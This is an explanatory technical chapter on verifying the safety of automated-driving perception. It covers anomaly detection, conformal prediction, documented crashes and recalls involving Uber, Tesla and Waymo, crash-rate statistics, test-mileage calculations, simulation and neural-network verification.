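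Detecting inputs unlike the training data can take an enormous amount of data. If the detector needs an example in each of ten intervals along every feature, three features require 1,000 examples and 20 features require 10²⁰. Practical methods do better than this, partly because real images occupy only a small part of such a space. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that the usual benchmarks may also have favourable properties, such as a clear gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, like that between photographs of dogs and house numbers. No such gap separates a pedestrian carrying a mattress from other pedestrians. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

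### Unknown obstacles in road scenes

In road scenes, the task is usually to mark the pixels that belong to an unfamiliar object. Researchers often train a network on Cityscapes, a set of street images with 19 classes, and test it on scenes that contain something outside those classes, such as an animal or lost cargo. The standard measure is the share of ordinary pixels that the detector marks at the threshold where it marks 95% of the unfamiliar pixels.

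Scores on this measure have improved a great deal. *OoDDINO* (2025) compared methods on a benchmark of small lost objects. The softmax method from 2017 wrongly marked 10.4% of ordinary pixels as anomalous, Mahalanobis distance 11.2%, and a 2023 method called RPL 2.5%. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (July 2026) reported 2.9% on a benchmark of larger anomalies, without retraining the network. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026), which also uses a model trained on images and text, reported 2.3% on a different benchmark. Because the benchmarks differ, these last two figures cannot be used to rank the methods.

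A rate of 2.9% is still high for a car. In an image with 2 million ordinary pixels, it means 58,000 wrongly marked pixels, and software has to decide which marked patches are real objects. Counting pixels also favours large objects. If a test set contains a fallen crate of 95,000 pixels and 50 bricks of 100 pixels each, a detector that marks the crate and misses every brick has found 95% of the unfamiliar pixels. *SAFe* (2026) uses a newer benchmark, OoDIS, which labels each object separately and so can expose this failure.

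An unfamiliar object is not necessarily dangerous, either. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, distinguishes anomalies, which are absent from the training data, from obstacles, which are present in it. A new sculpture beside the road is an anomaly that the car can ignore, while a familiar kind of traffic cone in its lane is an obstacle but not an anomaly.

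### The false-alarm problem

Even a low false-alarm rate adds up when a detector checks every frame. If it wrongly raises an alarm on 5% of ordinary frames and processes 10 frames a second, it produces

0.05 × 10 × 3,600 = 1,800 false alarms an hour

before any filtering over time. If the car meets one unfamiliar object an hour, in view for 2 seconds, and the detector catches it in 95% of frames, that gives 19 correct alarms. Only about 1% of all alarms are then real. To have one false alarm every ten hours without filtering, the detector could be wrong on only one frame in 360,000.

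Filtering over time seems to solve the problem of false alarms. If the system reacts only after five alarms in a row, and false alarms are independent, the chance of five false alarms in a row is 0.05⁵, or about one in 3 million. This is roughly one false reaction every 90 hours. Waiting for five alarms delays the reaction by about half a second, in which a car at 50 miles per hour travels 11 metres.

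But false alarms are rarely independent, because the sculpture that triggers one is still there in the next frame. If the 1,800 alarms an hour come in runs of 20 frames, they form 90 episodes, and a filter that waits for five in a row removes none of them. Developers therefore need to count false alarms per hour of recorded driving, with the filter running, rather than per frame or per pixel. They can tolerate more false alarms if the vehicle responds by slowing slightly than if it makes an emergency stop.

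### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the right answer. It works with any trained network. Developers first run the network on n labelled images that it did not train on, and compute for each one

s = 1 − (confidence in the correct class)

They choose an acceptable error rate α and sort these values from lowest to highest. The threshold q is the value at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a new image, the set contains every class with a confidence of at least 1 − q. With 999 images and α = 0.05, q is the 950th value. If that value is 0.9, the set contains every class with a confidence of at least 10%, which might be "pedestrian" and "cyclist". The guarantee is

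P(set contains the correct class) ≥ 1 − α

The proof assumes only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 999 images and the new one is equally likely. The new image's value of s is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. The network does not have to be accurate or well calibrated, though a poor one produces larger sets.

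A distribution shift violates the assumption. Suppose developers choose q on clear days, and the network gives the correct class less than 10% confidence in a fifth of fog images. The sets then contain the right answer for only 80% of fog images, although the system still treats them as 95% sets. Reweighting the clear-day images can help, but it has the same limits as it does for test scores. No set can contain the right answer for an object outside the known classes.

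The guarantee is also an average over all images. If 0.5% of images show cyclists at night and the sets for those images are right only half the time, the overall rate is still 95% as long as the other sets are right 95.2% of the time.

The same ranking can control false alarms. The system scores each new image for strangeness, using a measure such as feature distance, and raises an alarm if the image ranks among the strangest 5% compared with the held-out images. If ordinary images in use are exchangeable with the held-out ones, at most 5% of them cause an alarm on average. To limit false alarms to one in 360,000 ordinary images, developers need about 360,000 independent held-out images. If each run of 100 consecutive frames counts as one independent image, collecting them takes 1,000 hours of driving at 10 frames a second. The guarantee covers only false alarms. An alarm that went off at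 random on 5% of frames would also satisfy it, but would miss 95% of the frames that show something unfamiliar.

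## What has gone wrong with automated driving on public roads, and how often

A detector for unfamiliar inputs helps only when perception fails. On public roads, automated vehicles have also detected a hazard but then predicted its movement wrongly or planned badly.

Two US agencies supply most of the public record. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected accidents, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates possible vehicle defects. A company that finds a safety defect must file a recall report with NHTSA, even if it has already fixed the defect, as NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains. Companies write these reports themselves. In three recent ones, Waymo left the cause field blank, although it gave some causes elsewhere in the text.

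### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a 49-year-old woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a modified Volvo with an operator in the driver's seat. The road was dry and had street lighting, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

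The NTSB, as quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News, found that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. At 40 miles per hour, a car covers about 100 metres in 5.6 seconds, and hard braking on a dry road would stop it in about 23 metres.

The software labelled her at different times as a vehicle, "other" and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software reset its tracking, according to *Blind Spot*, a summary of the investigation. Smart Cities Dive also lists "pedestrian" among the labels, which does not fit the NTSB's finding.

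For example, suppose a woman walks at 1.4 metres per second, and the software measures her position ten times a second with a typical error of 10 centimetres. She moves 14 centimetres between two measurements, but the errors in the two positions also combine to about 14 centimetres, so the estimated velocity is nearly worthless. Over two seconds she moves 2.8 metres, and the same errors change the estimate by only about 5%. If the software drops her earlier positions, it has to start again with measurements a tenth of a second apart.

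At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to swerve around what it had classified as a stationary obstacle. It abandoned that plan when it identified a moving bicycle on a collision course. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 21 metres away. Uber's developers had disabled emergency steering and braking because these functions behaved erratically, so the car began to slow only gradually. It alerted the operator about 0.2 seconds before impact.

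Recognition, prediction and planning all failed in this crash, and so did the human backup. Fortune (2019) reports that the operator was watching a video on a mobile device. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut back to one safety driver in each test vehicle. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the woman and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is Uber's own claim, but it is plausible because the sensors had detected her early enough.

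### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone and needs human supervision. Its software is meant to detect when the camera view is degraded and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect the conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

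These failures started with sensing. The public documents do not show how much information the camera images still contained, so it is unclear whether a better network could have detected the vehicle ahead. In a separate failure of self-monitoring, the systems gave no warning, so drivers did not know they needed to take over.

Tesla began work on an update to the warning software on June 28, 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting that crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. When NHTSA closed this first stage of the investigation in March 2026, it did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

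NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. On July 2 it sent Tesla NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how Tesla defines "regressions" in the system's performance, and for all material related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla began removing radar from its approach in mid-2021. The title is suggestive but proves little by itself, and the request describes the defect as alleged. (NHTSA also opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).)

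### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's taxis carry no human driver, so nobody on board can correct an error. The company filed eight recalls between February 2024 and November 2026, counting the six in Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* and two newer ones. KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* (2025) describes the first three, which all followed minor collisions. The first was for software that could mispredict the movement of a towed vehicle. The second followed a crash into a utility pole, and the third followed 16 collisions with gates, chains and other obstacles that the software sometimes failed to detect. The table lists the other five.

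| Recall | Vehicles | Events behind it | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations | Installed by November 17, 2025; NHTSA is reviewing it |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | 1 flooded road | Temporary limits on where the cars drive, as of the filing |
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | 13 entries into closed areas | Installed by June 29, 2026; similar events followed |
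| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 incidents | Freeway service suspended, no final fix |
| Officers directing traffic, November 2026 | 4,488 | 1 collision | Installed by November 6, 2026 |

### Stopped school buses

The school-bus recall resulted from an interaction between two parts of the software, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On August 20, 2025, Waymo released a version that changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car moved off while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

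The cars had therefore recognised the bus and begun to yield. The prediction method had changed, and an existing planning rule, applied to the new predictions, caused a traffic violation. This resembles the negative flips that retraining can cause, although it is not clear from the filing that the changed method was a retrained network. A test of prediction accuracy alone could have missed the problem, since the new method may well have been more accurate on average.

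The first known event came on September 22, about a week after Waymo deployed the version widely. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating an increase in such events. No collisions occurred.

Violations continued after the fix. Austin's school district had documented 19 by early December (NPR, *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, 2025) and 23 by late January (Blad, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, 2026). Atlanta's schools counted nine from May 2025 onwards. Any of those nine that happened before the August release must have had another cause.

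One of the later cases had little to do with the original fault. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on January 12, 2026. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. The car needed the assistant's answer only because its software had not settled the question. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

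On November 9, 2026, NHTSA announced a review of whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew about had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Both statements can be true, since later changes may have fixed what the first update did not.

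### A flooded road

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down but kept going, as Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the incident happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away.

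Detection worked here, but the decision to continue was wrong, and the filing does not explain it. The software may have estimated the depth incorrectly, a perception error, or rated stopping on a fast road as the greater danger, a planning error.

Waymo first narrowed the operational design domain, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads that were likely to flood. These limits may not have been enough. *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that in May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas over cars entering flooded streets.

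### Construction zones and closed lanes

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, five of them on the same day. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo writes that the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the signs. It writes that in the Bay Area the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first is a planning failure and the second a recognition failure, and Waymo does not specify which cars were affected by each.

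The update addressed both causes. It also made cars slow down for possible construction zones, not just confirmed ones.

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles conducting a traffic break on a freeway in San Francisco, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. In a traffic break, police cars zigzag slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic and prevent overtaking. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police.

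On November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". It noted that the new incidents happened despite the corrections made after May. Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other markets, as Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports.

Waymo filed the closed-lane recall on November 19. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), it covers eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, none of which involved a collision or injury. It is unclear from the published accounts whether recognition or planning failed. Closures come in many layouts, so the June update may have handled the spring's closures but not the autumn's, or it may never have worked well.

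### An officer out of sight

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, this one for intersections where police direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car followed an officer's directions, then crashed after something temporarily blocked the officer from view. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a less reliable source, adds that the officer had signalled the car to stop on May 8, but that once cross traffic hid him, the car moved off and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. This may be the same event as one in a crash report filed with NHTSA, in which a Waymo car in Austin drove into an intersection where officers were directing traffic in May and collided with another car at 8 miles per hour, with no reported injuries.

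If this account is right, the car recognised and obeyed the signal, but stopped following it when the officer disappeared from view. Uber's software similarly lost a pedestrian's earlier positions when it changed her label. By contrast, most of the commercial cars that Wang and colleagues tested kept a traffic sign in memory until they had passed it.

### A child near a school

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a 9-year-old girl outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a queue and run into the road between two stopped vehicles. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The girl reported minor injuries.

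Waymo says its system detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before contact. The company estimates, using its own model, that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both figures are right, the car hit her with less than a fifth of the energy it would have had at 14 mph.

NHTSA is asking whether the car was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time, which is a question about planning. By Waymo's figures, the car slowed from 17 to 6 mph before it reached her. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so this took more distance than a full stop from 15 mph would have (17² − 6² = 253, and 15² = 225). If the car had been going 15 mph when she came into view at the same distance, the same braking would have stopped it before it reached her. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

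### Crash rates compared with human drivers

None of these cases shows how often automated cars crash. The best evidence on that is a study of 56 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* (2025), they had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had, 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians, and 82% fewer with cyclists and motorcyclists. The study was peer-reviewed, but Waymo's own researchers wrote it.

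Waymo has since reported that, over 270 million miles to the end of June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, regardless of fault. The data come from Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco.

*Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) gives differences in crash numbers as well as percentages for the 220 million miles to March 2026. It reports 45 fewer serious-injury crashes, a 94% reduction, which implies about 3 for Waymo and about 48 for human drivers over the same distance. The table applies the same arithmetic to the other outcomes. The intervals are too narrow because they treat crashes as independent and the human benchmark as exact.

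| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 48 | 3 | 94% | 82–99% |
| Airbag deployment | 373 | 67 | 82% | 77–86% |
| Any reported injury | 862 | 155 | 82% | 79–85% |

The Los Angeles Times found that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company put more cars on the road, even though its crash rate per million miles was falling.

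### Disputes about the benchmark

Whether a robotaxi fleet looks safer than human drivers depends on which human crash rate researchers compare it with. Suppose people have 2 crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 6 downtown. If they do three quarters of their driving in the suburbs and the rest downtown, their average is 3. A fleet that does three quarters of its driving downtown and the rest in the suburbs should be compared with a human rate of 5. If the fleet's actual rate is 4, it looks worse than human drivers when compared with the average of 3, but better when compared with the adjusted rate of 5.

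Comparing automated cars with the average human driver, rather than a sober driver in a new car, favours the company because the average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking. Researchers can raise the human crash rate to account for the many minor crashes that police never hear about, but the result then depends partly on the size of the adjustment.

Even so, Waymo's advantage would disappear only if the benchmark for injury crashes were more than five times too high, which seems unlikely. According to NPR, analyses of the data by journalists at Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI also support Waymo's claim.

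Waymo's comparison uses human crash rates for surface streets, so it does not show that its cars are safer than human drivers on freeways, where the construction-zone failures happened. Quartz (2026) points out that the cars drive only on roads the company has mapped in advance. Deaths are also too rare at this mileage to compare death rates precisely.

### What companies do not report

NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving and certain driver-assistance systems since 2021. How complete the reports are depends on each company's records. Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. Tesla reported the fatal crash in poor visibility seven months after it happened.

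Such gaps make comparisons between companies unreliable, because a company that records every scrape can look worse than one that misses serious crashes. Even with complete records, Tesla's driver-assistance figures would not be comparable with Waymo's, because human drivers in the Teslas prevent some crashes. The reporting rules also changed in June 2025 (Waymo, 2025), so a change in the counts around that date may be partly due to the new rules.

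Crash statistics leave out most of the failures behind Waymo's recent recalls. A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash rate. Many of the Austin violations became known because the buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles, and few other road users film them systematically. Given the fleet's mileage, NHTSA judged that there had probably been earlier incidents of this kind.

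In June 2026 CNN found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres, such as running red lights or driving into oncoming traffic. Waymo replied that these were largely isolated, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Calculating a rate would also require the number of miles driven, and human drivers make such manoeuvres too.

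### How a low crash rate and repeated failures can both be true

Most of these failures did not cause a crash, because other parts of the system still worked. A car that wrongly enters a closed lane can still brake for a worker in front of it. The error removes a margin of safety, and whether anyone gets hurt then depends on who is there and whether the rest of the system works.

The failures are also rare compared with the distance driven. In June 2026 Waymo's cars were covering more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate they would have driven about 23 million miles between October 1 and November 9, when the 11 closed-lane incidents happened. Over that distance, human drivers would have had about 90 injury crashes, and Waymo's cars would have had about 16 at their average rate. If each closed-lane incident had a 10% chance of injuring someone, the 11 together would add about one injury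 crash to the 16, and the reduction compared with human drivers would fall from 82% to about 81%.

Rare failures affect the statistics for serious crashes more. Over the same 23 million miles, human drivers would have had about 5 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with about 0.3 for Waymo. If each closed-lane incident had a 2% chance of killing or seriously injuring a road worker, the incidents would add about 0.2 serious crashes. Waymo's rate would rise by about 70% but would still be nearly 90% below the human benchmark. (The 10% and 2% are invented, since none of the 11 incidents caused an injury.) The added risk would also fall mainly on road workers, a small group, so an average over all miles would not show how much their risk had increased.

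Cars that share software also share its errors, so one fault can affect many cars at once, whereas a human driver who misreads a road closure misplaces only one. Seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on a single day. Shared software also allows quick repairs, and the first school-bus fix reached the whole fleet in less than two weeks. But each release can change how every car behaves. According to Waymo, the school-bus fault first appeared in the August 2025 release, so earlier crash records could not have revealed it.

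## How much testing would show that a perception system is safe

Ideally, a company would show that each software release is safe before the public encounters it. Test driving alone can hardly show that the risk of death is low enough, because even human drivers cause very few deaths per mile.

### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it causes fewer deaths than human drivers. They took the human rate as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The simplest case is a fleet that has no deaths at all. If each mile carries an independent probability F of a death, the chance of driving n miles without one is

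(1 − F)ⁿ ≈ e^(−Fn)

This falls to 5% when Fn = ln 20, or about 2.996. At the human rate,

n = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A system no safer than human drivers would have at most a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. A fleet that does so has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers.

The latest full-year rate gives almost the same answer. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which requires 272 million test miles. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would require 294 million, but rates tend to be lower early in the year. In 2014, for example, the first quarter's rate was 0.99 and the full year's was 1.08, according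 to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate*.

A safe system can easily fail this test. One that causes half as many deaths per mile as human drivers has only a 22% chance of covering the distance without a death. After one death, the fleet needs 431 million miles in total to support the same claim, and after two it needs 572 million.

Showing a modest improvement takes much longer. Suppose human drivers would cause D deaths over the test distance, and the system's true rate is 20% lower. The expected number of deaths is then 0.8D, with a standard deviation of √(0.8D). The expected difference, 0.2D, is distinguishable from chance at the 95% level only if it is at least 1.645 × √(0.8D). This requires a D of about 54, or about 5 billion miles. Even at that distance, a fleet that really is 20% safer would pass the test only about half the time.

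In 2016 no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, according to Paddock in GlobalSpec. Kalra and Paddock concluded that proving safety by test driving before release was impossible, because existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years. Waymo's fleet now drives more than 4 million miles a week, or 272 million miles in about 16 months. But the fleet is already carrying passengers, so this evidence comes too late to justify its release.

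### Counting crashes instead of deaths

Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that testers should count crashes, which are far more common than deaths. He argued that seat belts and airbags, which driverless cars will still have, keep most crashes from killing anyone. He estimated that this would take about 1 million miles, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. The table applies the zero-event formula to the human rates that RAND used, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* lists them.

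| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |
| Any crash, including estimated unreported ones | 382 | 0.8 million |

Crash counts are useful evidence, but they support a claim about deaths only if automated cars' crashes are about as deadly as human drivers' crashes. By RAND's figures, human drivers have about 350 crashes for every death. An automated system with a tenth as many crashes would cause just as many deaths if each crash were ten times as likely to kill someone. This could happen if the system avoided nearly all parking scrapes but occasionally failed to detect a pedestrian and hit them without braking.

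### What an update or a new city does to the evidence

The mileage calculation assumes that the system and its death rate don't change. Suppose a company releases new software every six weeks and its fleet drives 4 million miles a week. Each release then covers 24 million miles. If nobody dies over that distance, the company has shown only that the rate is below 12.5 deaths per 100 million miles, which is about 11 times the human rate.

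Miles from earlier releases still count for something, because most of the car's behaviour carries over. How much they count depends on how sure the engineers are about the update. If they are 99% sure that it left the death rate at 0.5 per 100 million miles, but a hidden fault would raise the rate to 100, the expected rate is

0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 100 ≈ 1.5

which is already worse than the human average. Earlier miles cannot settle this, because the old software did not have the fault.

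A new city changes the mix of situations even if the software stays the same. If the system's rate is 0.5 on clear roads but 20 in snow, a fleet in a warm city would measure 0.5. In a city where 5% of miles are snowy, the same cars would have a rate of about 1.5. (All the rates in these two examples are invented.)

### Why a detector's score is not a crash risk

Developers can run a detector benchmark in hours, but they cannot convert its miss rate into a crash rate. A rough formula shows what else they would need:

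crashes per mile = dangerous encounters per mile × P(the misses last too long for the car to avoid a crash) × P(nobody else prevents it)

A typical benchmark of single images measures none of these three factors. Suppose two detectors get the same score because each misses 5% of pedestrians in single frames, and a car hits a pedestrian only if its detector misses them in ten frames in a row. If the first detector's misses are independent from frame to frame, the chance that the car hits a given pedestrian is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in 10 trillion. If the second detector either sees a given pedestrian in every frame or misses them in every frame, the chance is one in 20.

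Most benchmarks also give a distant pedestrian on the pavement the same weight as one in the car's lane. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) proposed measuring how much a planner's plan changes when it is given the detector's output instead of the correct labels. This gives more weight to the errors that matter for driving, but the score then also depends on the planner.

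The size of the test set is another limit. A detector that misses none of 10,000 independent pedestrians has shown a miss rate below 0.03%. If a car meets a pedestrian in its path every 100 miles and misses 0.03% of them, it has a dangerous miss every 333,000 miles. Human drivers cover about 91 million miles per death. Most dangerous misses would not kill anyone, but a benchmark of this size is still too small to show that a detector is as safe as a human driver.

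### Accelerated testing

Testers can get more information from each test drive by simulating dangerous situations far more often than they occur and then correcting for it. The correction uses the same weights as for test scores, q(x)/p(x), where q(x) is how often situation x occurs on the road and p(x) is how often it occurs in the simulator:

estimated crash rate = (1/N) Σ cᵢ q(xᵢ)/p(xᵢ)

Here N is the number of simulated drives, and cᵢ is 1 if drive i ended in a crash and 0 otherwise.

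Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars in one drive out of 100,000, and the system hits the child in 2% of those cases. If it never crashes otherwise, its crash rate is one in 5 million drives. Testers who simulate ordinary traffic would need 500 million drives to see 100 crashes. If they instead put the child in half the drives, 10,000 drives include 5,000 such cases and about 100 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.00001 / 0.5 = 0.00002, so the estimate is

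100 × 0.00002 / 10,000 = 0.0000002

or one in 5 million, with 50,000 times fewer drives.

This only works if the testers know which situations are dangerous. The other 5,000 drives each have a weight of about 2, so a single crash among them would raise the estimate a thousandfold. If none of them crashes, the testers can conclude only that such drives crash less than 0.06% of the time, a limit 3,000 times the estimated rate. The testers also have to know how often children really run out, because any error in that frequency carries over directly to the estimate.

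In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained software to find dangerous situations. Simulated cars around the test vehicle learned from real driving data when to make a risky manoeuvre, such as cutting in, and the team reweighted the results to keep the crash estimate unbiased. Most moments in traffic contain no information about crashes, so the team removed them from the software's training data and joined the critical ones together. The method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

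They also tested a real car on a track, surrounded by simulated vehicles. The car received data about these vehicles rather than detecting them with its own sensors, so the result concerns its driving decisions and provides little evidence about its perception.

### Generated scenes and what they leave out

Testing perception in a simulator requires realistic sensor data. Generative world models are neural networks that produce this data by predicting what the sensors would record next, given the scene so far and the car's actions. Because the data responds to the car's actions, engineers can test perception and planning together in a closed loop. *GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that generates video from several cameras at once and lets engineers set the weather, the road layout and the positions of other road users. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes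 a model built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 that generates camera and lidar data. Its examples include a tornado and an elephant on the road.

Critics object that a simulator contains only what its designers added or what was in the data used to build it. A simulator built from the two miles of highway that Pomerleau recorded for ALVINN would have had grass beside the road the whole way, and the network would have passed every test in it.

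Supporters of simulation can reply that it combines known parts into new situations. With 50 road layouts, 30 manoeuvres, 20 kinds of pedestrian and 10 kinds of weather, a simulator can produce 300,000 combinations, and no fleet will have recorded most of them. A world model pretrained on general video can also draw on events that the company's cars have never encountered. When a car encounters something unexpected, engineers can add it to the simulator and test every later release against it.

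These replies make a good case for using simulators to find failures, but they don't show that a simulator can measure a crash rate. That rate depends on how often each kind of scene occurs, and a model can draw an elephant without containing any information about how often elephants appear on the road. If one new scene in 500 is of a kind the company has never recorded, according to the Good–Turing estimate, testers don't know the right weights for those scenes, even if the simulator happens to include some of them.

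Generated images may also differ from real ones in ways that people cannot see but detectors respond to, like the fragile patterns behind adversarial examples. A detector could then perform better or worse in the simulator than it would on real images of the same scenes. Developers can check for this by recreating recorded drives in the simulator and comparing, object by object, what the detector misses in the real and generated images. This check covers only scenes that the fleet has recorded.

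### What a proof of robustness states

Formal verification uses mathematical proof instead of sampling. Its usual target for an image classifier is local robustness. For one image x with correct class c and a limit ε, the proof establishes that

f_c(x′) > f_k(x′) for every other class k and every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i

where f_k is the network's score for class k. An attack can try only some of the altered images, but a proof covers all of them. If each of the 150,528 values in an image may rise or fall by one brightness level, there are up to 3^150,528 images to cover.

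Verifiers manage this by calculating with ranges. Suppose a tiny network takes one input x between 0 and 1, and its answer is correct as long as this score is positive:

s = 0.2 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

The first ReLU lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so the range calculation gives s a lower limit of 0.2 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.3, which is too low to prove the property. The verifier then splits the input range at 0.5. In the lower half, the second ReLU is always zero, so s is at least 0.2. In the upper half, the first ReLU is at least 0.5 and the second is at most 0.5, so s is also at least 0.2, which completes the proof.

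In a large network, the verifier may have to split the problem into cases many times. If 50 units can each be on or off, there are 2⁵⁰ cases, or about 10¹⁵. Tighter ranges let a good verifier rule out most of these cases in groups, but large networks are still hard to verify.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

Each year, research teams compare their verifiers in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists the networks in the latest one. The table shows some of them.

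| Task | Weights | Values per input | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| Vision transformers, small photographs | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 |
| ResNets, small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 |
| VGG16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 |

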